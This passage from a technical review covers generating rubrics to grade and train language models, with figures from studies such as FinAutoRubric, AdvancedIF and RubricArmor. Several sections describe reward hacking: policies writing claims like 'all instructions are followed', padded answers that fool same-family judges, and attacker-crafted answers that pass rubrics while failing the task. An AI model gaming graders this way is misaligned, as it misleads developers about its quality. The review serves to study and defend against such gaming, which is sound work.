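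Bansal and colleagues say the method needs no correct answer for each question, but the search score in their experiment depends on whether a passage contains the known answer. A company that wanted to use the method on its own documents would need a substitute for that part of the reward.

### Expert guidance for financial research

In *FinAutoRubric*, experts write a library of principles for investment research and screen a bank of criteria drafted by models. The company LinqAlpha developed the method with several partners for questions whose answers depend on current figures, such as a company's debt relative to its earnings.

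To build the bank, a model removes the company names and dates from analysts' questions, and a program groups questions that need the same kind of analysis. Models then use the principles to write criteria for each group, and the experts remove duplicate or unnecessary tasks. The finished bank has 200 tasks with 1,224 criteria, about six per task.

For a new question, a model looks for a matching task in the bank. If none fits completely, it writes task criteria from the principles. A writer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then searches for the figures a correct answer should contain and runs any calculations. It sees neither a reference answer nor the responses to be graded. A reviewer model from another family, Claude Opus 5, reopens the sources and recalculates the values.

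A program first divides 100 points equally among the question's requirements. The reviewer can then shift points, but the results the user requested must together have more than half of the total. For one question on the retailer QVC's debt, the two requested ratios and the earnings figure used to calculate them each started with 25 points. The reviewer raised each ratio to 30 and cut the earnings figure to 15.

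The developers compared these rubrics with experts' rubrics from three public benchmarks. The baselines were five other generators that used the same model to write rubrics but didn't have the expert guidance. The table gives results for the 50 questions of BigFinanceBench. The score gap is the average difference, on a 100-point scale, between the scores the same response gets from the generated rubric and the expert rubric.

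| Method | Kendall's tau | Score gap | Coverage, same value required | Coverage, values ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One query | 0.488 | 26.3 | 32.5% | 65.1% |
| TICK | 0.522 | 31.1 | 20.5% | 74.1% |
| RocketEval | 0.499 | 29.1 | 22.2% | 70.2% |
| Qworld | 0.423 | 26.1 | 24.1% | 91.8% |
| EvalAgent | 0.491 | 26.4 | 24.2% | 89.9% |
| FinAutoRubric | 0.616 | 19.0 | 60.8% | 77.7% |

Qworld has the highest coverage when matching ignores values, but the lowest rank agreement. A criterion like "states the debt ratio" then counts as a match, even though a response with the wrong ratio would get full credit. This is one reason coverage and rank agreement can differ so much. FinAutoRubric's advantage in coverage comes entirely from including the right figures.

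On the 27 questions of Finance Agent Benchmark, FinAutoRubric did better than every baseline on tau (0.678 against 0.620 for the best baseline), score gap (19.2 points against 19.9) and coverage with values (80.8 per cent against 46.4). On 48 questions from FrontierFinance, it again had the highest coverage with values (40.7 per cent against 32.9), but EvalAgent did slightly better on tau (0.536 against 0.510) and score gap (20.7 points against 22.2). Apart from coverage, the differences between FinAutoRubric and the strongest baseline on both benchmarks are within the margin of error.

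These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the experts' guidance, because FinAutoRubric also does far more work per question. The writer has up to an hour and the reviewers up to 50 minutes, whereas the baselines use one query or a short fixed procedure. The developers tested the components by removing them on BigFinanceBench:

| Version | Kendall's tau | Score gap | Coverage, same value required |
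|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.616 | 19.0 | 60.8% |
| Without the bank | 0.581 | 18.4 | 56.0% |
| Without the reviews | 0.523 | 28.5 | 41.9% |
| Without matching questions to tasks | 0.485 | 24.3 | 57.9% |

Removing the bank lowers tau by only 0.035 and slightly improves the score gap. Removing the reviews, which models carry out under the experts' instructions, does much more damage. The bottom row may exaggerate the importance of matching, because 11 of that version's 50 runs failed and the developers counted failures as zero. On the 37 questions for which a finished run produced a usable tau, the average is 0.616, the same as for the full system, though those questions may have been easier. Still, there is little sign that the experts' bank improves the ranking much when a run succeeds. Every version kept some expert instructions, so the value of the guidance as a whole is unknown.

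The developers also asked three in-house analysts to choose between the expert rubric and FinAutoRubric's for 45 questions, without telling them which was which. The analysts preferred FinAutoRubric's in 107 of 135 judgments and the experts' in 21. All three preferred FinAutoRubric's overall, but for different reasons. One wanted more points for the final result, while another wanted credit for every step of a calculation. The analysts may share the standards of the company that built the system. Still, their preference is strong enough to suggest that low agreement with an expert rubric isn't always due to a flaw in the generator, particularly on FrontierFinance, where experts' rubrics listed many facts that the questions didn't ask for.

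The developers haven't tested the rubrics as training rewards.

### A generator trained on experts' rubrics

Experts can also teach a generator by example. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to produce an expert's rubric from a prompt, using thousands of expert-written rubrics obtained through the data vendor Surge. On prompts held out from training, the model's match with the experts' criteria, measured by F1, rose from 0.639 to 0.790.

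The starting figure is higher than those Skalnes and colleagues found on HealthBench, probably because most of the requirements are written in the instructions themselves. In one of He and colleagues' examples, a user asks for five to eight hikes in the Ozarks, ordered by duration, with trail names in bold, italics and underlining. The expert's seven criteria cover requirements like these, and a generator could derive all of them from the conversation. The generator mainly has to learn how finely to divide the request and which earlier instructions still apply.

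Examples may be less useful in medicine. A generator could learn from thousands of physicians' rubrics that doctors usually list warning signs, but it would still need the right signs for a condition the examples didn't cover. Supplying more information with each question might help a trained generator, as it mostly did for QSRG in Tkachenko and colleagues' comparison.

He and colleagues then used the generator's rubrics to train another copy of Llama 4 Maverick as the policy. The share of responses that met every expert criterion on their AdvancedIF benchmark rose from 51.4 to 58.1 per cent. The policy gained 2.9 points on MultiChallenge, a test of longer conversations, and almost nothing on IFEval, where it already scored 90.

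The trained generator probably accounts for only part of this gain. He and colleagues also trained the judge on human verdicts, which raised its agreement with people from 0.515 to 0.728, about the same as o3-mini's. They added two criteria to every rubric because early policies had learned to write claims such as "all instructions are followed". They gave a reward only if a response met every criterion. When they instead rewarded the share of criteria met, the policy reached 53.6 per cent, a gain of 2.2 points. He and colleagues don't report a run that changes only the generator, replacing it with the untrained one, which would show what the experts' rubrics contributed.

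The experts' work is also expensive. If "thousands" means 3,000 rubrics, they would cost roughly $90,000 to $170,000 at the rates in Shah and colleagues' study, although rubrics for instructions may be quicker to write. But the trained generator can then write any number of rubrics without further expert labour.

### Writing a sample and reviewing the rest

A developer can combine these approaches by having experts write some rubrics themselves and review the generator's drafts for the remaining questions. Suppose clinicians write rubrics for 300 of 20,000 medical questions without seeing any drafts, which would cost $9,000 to $17,000 at Shah and colleagues' rates. The generator writes rubrics for the same 300 questions, and the clinicians compare the two sets. If the generator omits a certain kind of warning in 5 per cent of its rubrics, the clinicians will find the omission in about 15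 of the 300. They can then add one seed criterion to correct the problem throughout the training set.

A sample is much worse at finding rare omissions. If a generator makes a particular mistake in one rubric out of 1,000, a sample of 300 has only a 26 per cent chance of including it. To find such cases, experts must review many more rubrics, though reviewing a draft should take less time than writing one.

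For every task in *Xpertbench*, Claude Opus 4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro drafts a rubric from the task and an expert's reference answer. An expert then develops the draft into the final criteria and weights, at least one other expert reviews them, and senior experts spot-check about 30 per cent of the tasks.

Reviewers may accept a plausible draft and overlook what is missing, which is why Sharma and colleagues banned drafts written by models. A clinician who reads five sensible criteria for the warfarin question might approve them all without noticing that none mentions urgent headaches. A clinician writing the criteria from scratch has to think about what a good answer needs.

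*FinAutoRubric*'s blind review offers some evidence that reviewers can miss even visible errors. Three of the 45 expert rubrics contained a factual error, such as a claim that revenue fell in two of Intel's divisions in 2024, when it rose in both. Two of the three analysts used an AI assistant to check figures, and both identified all three errors. The third analyst didn't use the assistant, mentioned none of the errors, and in one case preferred the rubric with the error. The sample is very small, but an omission should be harder to spot than a wrong figure.

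Writing a rubric may also help experts work out what they think. In a study of *iRULER* (2026), a tool for editing the rubric a language model uses to assess writing, one participant said that creating his own rubric helped him clarify what he wanted to evaluate. Editing a rubric can also help. Another participant noticed from the feedback that the criterion for organization was also affecting grammar, so she narrowed it. An expert who only reads a draft rubric would not see that feedback.

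None of the projects described here compares experts who edit a machine's draft with experts who start from nothing. Shah and colleagues' clinicians could choose either method, so differences between the two groups could reflect the clinicians or the cases. A proper test would assign experts to a method at random, record their time, and have other experts look for missing and incorrect criteria in both sets of rubrics. Editing may not even be faster. The maintainers in *DOGBENCH* took longer to edit and approve a rubric than Shah and colleagues' clinicians typically spent on theirs, although the tasks were very different.

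Until someone runs that test, developers can make omissions easier to notice by changing what experts review. The *DOGBENCH* maintainers commented on patches before they saw any criteria, so a draft rubric couldn't influence what they looked for. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* also tries to learn criteria from experts' comments on a text. Developers could also adapt Rubricon's negative probing so that a clinician, instead of a model, looks for the defects. The clinician would then see a response that gets full marks but never tells the patient when to go to hospital, which would reveal the missing criterion about urgent headaches.

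## Blind spots shared by generator, judge and policy

A defect can survive training if the generator, the judge and the policy all overlook it for the same reason. This is a realistic danger, because language models often make the same mistakes on exam questions. There is less evidence from rubrics, but some of it is encouraging, since models can find omissions in both their own rubrics and those written by experts.

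If the generator leaves urgent headaches out of the warfarin rubric and the policy never mentions them either, training on that rubric can't correct the omission. The policy still scores high if the developer tests it with another model-written rubric that has the same gap. Training and testing can also miss a false belief, such as a wrong dose of bicarbonate that the generator, judge and policy all accept.

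Using models from different companies for the three roles helps only if those models miss different things.

### Why a second check may add little

Suppose two checks, such as a rubric and a later review, each miss 20 per cent of defects. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent. If the misses have a correlation of ρ, and p is the share that each check misses, then

share missed by both = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

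With the illustrative values p = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, this comes to 0.04 + 0.08 = 12 per cent, or three times as many.

Sampling several rubrics from one generator has a similar limit. Suppose each draft misses 20 per cent of the defects, and half of these misses are systematic, so they occur in every draft, while the rest vary by chance between drafts. The table shows the share of defects still missed if the developer keeps every criterion from every draft.

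| Drafts | All misses independent | Half of the misses systematic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10.0% |

The second draft catches most of the chance misses, and the next three together reduce the total by only about one point. RubricBench's results stay flat with up to 32 sampled rubrics, which is consistent with this pattern.

A less accurate check can be more useful than a more accurate one if it misses different defects from the generator. If the generator misses 20 per cent of defects and an expert independently misses 30 per cent, 0.2 × 0.3 = 6 per cent go undetected. That is half the share left by a second model that also misses 20 per cent, but whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the generator's. Some defects are hard for everyone to notice, though, so an expert's misses are unlikely to be completely independent of a model's.

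### Shared errors on other tasks

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33 per cent. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

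Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, probably to people as well. The percentages also can't be used as ρ in the formula above, because they measure how often two models agree when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong.

Choosing models from different companies may not reduce shared blind spots much. On the first leaderboard, agreement was only 2 points higher for two models from the same developer, but about 13 points higher for two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average. People training a policy tend to choose accurate models as generators and judges, and accurate models' errors overlap most. On the second leaderboard, a shared developer (7 points) or architecture (8 points) mattered more than accuracy (5 points). One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.9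 per cent of the time when both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated link between them.

In one test, each judge model used its own answers as the answer key. The judges systematically overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as correct if they had made the same mistake. Some judges greatly overrated models from their own company. This problem is smaller when a rubric criterion states the fact to check for, but the grade then depends on whether the generator got that fact right.

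The task closest to rubric grading was rating how well résumés fit job descriptions. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between their deviations from the human ratings was about 0.65. This is probably higher than the correlation between the models' actual errors, because a mistake in the human rating shifts both models' deviations in the same direction.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) measured similarity between models in a way that adjusts for accuracy and accounts for the probability a model gives each option. According to Kim and colleagues, it also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and that judges are biased towards models similar to themselves. Both studies used data from HuggingFace's Open LLM Leaderboard, so they are not fully independent.

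Shared errors also limit how much a developer can gain by combining models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer.

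The last figure is encouraging for omissions, because a developer can keep a criterion such as urgent headaches even if only one model out of 15 lists it. The difficulty is recognizing that criterion among many useless ones, as in the due diligence study.

### Recognizing a bad criterion

*Rubrics on Trial* directly tests whether models notice defects in rubrics. A language model added a plausible but harmful criterion to rubrics from three benchmarks. Two other models then had to pick the better rubric, either by reading both versions or by comparing responses written to fit each one. The table shows the percentage of correct choices.

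| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, rubrics | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, responses | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, rubrics | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 72 | 84 | 36 | 77 |
| HealthBench | 40 | 91 | 15 | 76 |
| ResearchQA | 38 | 73 | 34 | 65 |

The models did worse than guessing in five of six cases when they read only the rubrics. They may have preferred the rubric with more criteria because it looked more thorough, or ties may have counted as errors. They did much better when they could see what the harmful criterion did to a response, so a model can miss a defect in a rubric and still recognize its effects.

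The test covers only harmful additions that a language model generated. It doesn't show whether models would detect a missing criterion, or a harmful one that no model would deliberately add.

### When the evaluator resembles the training judge

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* shows how much a trained policy's scores can depend on which model grades it. Its small policy, Qwen3-4B, was trained on RubricHub's synthesized medical rubrics with Doubao-mini as the judge. Three other models graded the policy's answers, including Doubao-lite, which is from the same family as the training judge. The table shows scores on HealthBench's conversation-specific criteria and its general consensus criteria, before and after training.

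| Evaluator | Conversation-specific criteria | Consensus criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao-lite | 38.1 → 55.8 | 78.0 → 69.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 26.6 → 32.1 | 54.1 → 26.0 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | – | 33.7 → 14.4 |

A developer who used only Doubao-lite as judge would see a gain of almost 18 points and a loss of 8. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as judge, the gain is under 6 points and the loss is 28. The larger Qwen3-8B fell from 62.5 to 29.5 on the consensus criteria with DeepSeek as judge. In a repeat of the 4B experiment, two thirds of the eventual loss on these criteria happened in the first 50 of 300 training steps.

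The policy seems to have moved towards answers that the Doubao models accept too easily. Doubao-lite passed and DeepSeek failed the answer on 27.5 per cent of the consensus criteria before training, and on 44 to 46 per cent after it. The trained policy's answers were also about four times as long. Given the message "My baby has a fever", it wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both consensus criteria for that conversation, one of which required that the referral not be buried in the text.

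DeepSeek may be wrong when the two judges disagree. Its agreement with physicians was 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, slightly below the 0.65 for an average physician. It did worst on criteria about complex responses (0.45, against 0.57 for physicians), which may matter here because the trained policy writes long answers. However, all three evaluators recorded a decline, so the uncertainty is mainly about how large the decline was.

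The policy was a Qwen model, so this isn't self-preference in the usual sense, where a judge favors its own writing. The same paper has a small test of a closer case, whether a judge favors criteria it wrote. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the grouped version of the rubrics and also graded the policies trained on them. When Doubao-lite wrote the groups instead, the policy's score on the consensus criteria fell from 39.8 to 38.1. That difference is smaller than the variation between training runs, but the comparison has only one run for each version.

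### Missing criteria or a bad way of adding them up

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the decline to summing scores across criteria, because grouping the criteria recovered 8.9 points as scored by DeepSeek, about a third of the loss. But another experiment in the paper gives about as much support to the explanation that the rubrics left something out. It added one criterion to every rubric, requiring a response to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the user. This recovered 8.2 points without lowering the score on conversation-specific criteria.

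Combining this criterion with the grouped and rewritten rubrics brought the score to 43.1, still 11 points below the untrained model. Because the added criterion closely resembles the consensus criteria used in the test, some of its benefit may come from training the model for that test specifically. Even so, the rubrics lacked a requirement that could prevent a substantial part of the damage.

The training judge didn't apply the new criterion well. It marked 54 per cent of the untrained model's answers as failing. Stuffing those answers with terms from the rubric raised the failure rate to 82 per cent, but deleting the sentence with the key advice raised it only to 57 per cent. The judge detected clutter much more readily than missing advice, and even a complete rubric won't correct omissions that the judge doesn't detect.

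The same rubrics did no such damage when used to select training examples. The researchers fine-tuned a policy on RubricHub's published responses, each of which had the highest rubric score among six candidates, and it scored 66.3 on the consensus criteria, well above the untrained model. A blind spot seems much less harmful when the rubric is only used to choose among existing responses than when the policy can keep searching for new ways to score well.

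The decline also varied by subject. On four general questions about appropriateness, the trained policies lost 29 points in medicine, 11 in science and 7 in dialogue, but gained 16 in writing. In science, DeepSeek rated the untrained model's answer better overall in 1 per cent of the pairs with a clear winner, while GPT-5.6-luna did so in 90 per cent. Models from different families don't always share standards, so adding a second evaluator from another family can reveal a problem.

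### Searching for bad answers that pass

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, try to find a rubric's gaps before training starts. Their method, RubricArmor, begins with a rubric written from the question alone and then repeats these steps:

1. An attacker model writes a complete answer that should satisfy every criterion but still fail the task, and explains what is wrong with it.
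2. A judge grades the answer with the rubric. The attack continues only if the answer gets full marks.
3. A quality judge, which doesn't see the rubric, decides whether the claimed defect is real and seriously harms the answer.
4. A repair model changes the rubric so that it detects the defect.
5. The first judge checks that the answer now loses points, and a reviewer model checks that the other valid criteria are intact.

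The process ends after seven rounds, or earlier if three rounds in a row produce no accepted change. In one example, the user asks for the capital of France and the rubric checks only that the answer is Paris. The attacker writes that Paris is the capital but places it in Asia, and the repaired rubric checks the location too.

RubricArmor is similar to Rubricon's negative probing, but it requires independent confirmation of the defect and then tests the repair. With Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite writing the rubrics and GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, average preference accuracy on nine test sets rose from 70.1 per cent with the original rubrics to 77.1 per cent, compared with 74.0 per cent for the best rival method. The rubrics grew only from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria on JudgeBench, so the gain comes from better criteria rather than more of them.

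Writing out the bad answer was important. Accuracy was 71.7 per cent when the attacker only described possible defects. It was 72.8 per cent when the attacker wrote an answer that satisfied the rubric, but without a deliberate flaw and without anyone confirming a defect. This fits the finding in *Rubrics on Trial* that models judge a rubric better after seeing responses.

Yang and colleagues also trained three small policies with GRPO on rubrics for 2,000 WildChat prompts. RubricArmor's rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. The table shows two of the tests, AlpacaEval (win rates adjusted for length) and HealthBench Hard (averages over five aspects of quality, scored with physicians' criteria).

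| Policy and test | Before training | Original rubrics | Best rival method | RubricArmor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, AlpacaEval | 15.6 | 18.2 | 22.8 | 24.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AlpacaEval | 28.9 | 30.2 | 32.4 | 33.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, AlpacaEval | 40.0 | 41.7 | 42.2 | 42.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, HealthBench Hard | 25.2 | 25.4 | 26.6 | 27.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HealthBench Hard | 28.9 | 29.6 | 30.8 | 32.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, HealthBench Hard | 35.3 | 36.0 | 37.2 | 37.9 |

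The lead over the best rival is at most 1.5 points in these tests, and some of the smaller leads could be chance. GPT-4.1 graded all the tests, and GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller model from the same family, was the training judge. The Doubao results show that an evaluator from the same family can make a policy look better than it is. The HealthBench results are somewhat more independent, because no model wrote the criteria. On accuracy, though, the 3B policy trained on RubricArmor's rubrics scored 20.0, against 20.4 for the one trained on the original rubrics.

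### Whether a model can find its own blind spots

In RubricArmor, one model plays every role except the judge that applies the rubric, so the search can find only defects that this model can identify when looking for them. These still include many omissions. In RubricBench's savings question, for instance, an attacker might well identify an answer with an invented interest rate as poor.

The method is less promising when the model lacks the necessary knowledge. If it can't identify which headaches are dangerous in a patient on warfarin, the attacker can't deliberately write an answer that omits them. If an answer omitted them by chance, the quality judge would probably not confirm the defect. The quality judge can also confirm a defect that isn't real, and Yang and colleagues warn that such an error can then enter the rubric.

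The gain from RubricArmor depended heavily on the model that ran the search. The table shows JudgeBench accuracy in per cent, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge throughout.

| Model that ran the search | Original rubrics | RubricArmor | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 62.1 | 73.6 | 11.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.5 | 64.8 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 67.7 | 76.1 | 8.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 83.5 | 87.5 | 4.0 |
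| GLM-5.1 | 85.4 | 86.3 | 0.9 |

Gemini and GPT-4.1 started from almost the same accuracy, but Gemini gained more than three times as much. GPT-4.1 may be worse at finding errors, or it may share blind spots with the judge, which is from the same model family. Either would mean the model's own abilities limit the search. DeepSeek and GLM may have gained little partly because their original rubrics had less to fix.

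JudgeBench is also a favorable test, because its questions have objectively correct answers that a model can often work out with more effort. With Gemini, RubricArmor gained 12 to 13 points on the knowledge, reasoning and mathematics questions, but only 4 on another benchmark's general chat questions. Having clinicians attack the finished medical rubrics and count the serious defects the models had missed would be a better test of blind spots.

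### What experts leave out

Experts have blind spots too. Software maintainers, for example, accepted criteria from synthesized rubrics that they hadn't thought of themselves. Experts may leave out what seems obvious to them, and two doctors with similar training may leave out the same things, so the formula for correlated misses also applies to experts.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also shows that prompt-specific rubrics can miss a serious decline in a policy's answers even when experts write them. After training, the policy did better on the HealthBench criteria that physicians wrote for individual conversations but much worse on the consensus criteria, which physicians also wrote.

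In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues tested whether a model could improve human-written rubrics during training. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B separately on 1,500 general prompts and 1,864 expert-written science and mathematics problems. The human rubrics averaged about 10 criteria for the general prompts and 18 for the expert-written problems.

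At each training step, o3-mini compared eight pairs of responses to each prompt. One response in each pair came from the current policy, and the other from an earlier version. o3-mini wrote new criteria for differences that the rubric didn't cover, and a further step merged duplicates. This added about eight criteria per prompt. GPT-4.1-mini then graded the responses using both the human criteria and the new ones.

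The study also trained policies on rubrics that o3-mini wrote from the question alone, giving another direct comparison of human-written and synthesized rubrics. The first two columns show scores on human-written criteria for prompts not used in training.

| Training rubrics | General prompts | Expert prompts | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
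| None (before training) | 55.4 | 33.6 | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 | 34.7 |
| Synthesized | 58.8 | 37.1 | 39.5 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 36.6 |
| Human-written | 61.0 | 39.2 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 | 36.2 |
| Human-written, plus criteria from single responses | 62.9 | 40.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 | 33.6 |
| Human-written, plus criteria from comparisons with the previous step's policy | 63.2 | 41.5 | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 | 38.1 |

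The human rubrics beat the synthesized ones by about two points on the human-written criteria. Gunjal and colleagues found a similar difference, 2.8 points, for rubrics written without a reference answer. As in that study, the test probably favored the human rubrics. On AlpacaEval, the human rubrics' 7-point lead disappears after adjustment for length, and the differences on Arena-Hard and GPQA are under one point.

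Adding criteria from comparisons produced better results than the human rubrics on every measure. The policy scored about two points higher on human-written criteria, although a model wrote the additions. It gained 8.6 points on AlpacaEval, or 2.4 after adjusting for length. The 1.9-point gain on GPQA could easily be due to chance.

These gains come only partly from correcting experts' oversights. Some of the new criteria concern faults that may appear only during training, such as switching languages mid-response. A chemist writing a rubric in advance has no reason to mention this. In one chemistry task, however, the new criteria required a way to purify the product and a way to monitor the reaction. The human rubric's 20 criteria included neither, perhaps because a chemist would take both steps for granted.

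More criteria are not always better. Adding criteria drawn from single responses produced most of the gain on the human-written tests, but lowered the GPQA score by 2.6 points. Rezaei and colleagues don't report a training run that adds criteria to the synthesized rubrics, so we can't tell whether those rubrics would have gained more from the additions than the human-written ones.

Comparing responses during training can detect faults as they appear, which Gunjal and colleagues tried to predict with pitfalls, without measurable benefit. But it can't detect an omission that was present from the start and never changed. The instruction requires o3-mini to base every new criterion on one of the two responses and not to use its own knowledge, so if neither version of the policy mentions urgent headaches, the comparison gives no reason to add the criterion.

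Comparing an expert's rubric with a model's has the same limit, because the comparison can't reveal a requirement that both omit. Clinicians could look for such requirements by reading the trained policy's answers without a rubric. They might then notice that the answer never tells the warfarin patient when to go to hospital.
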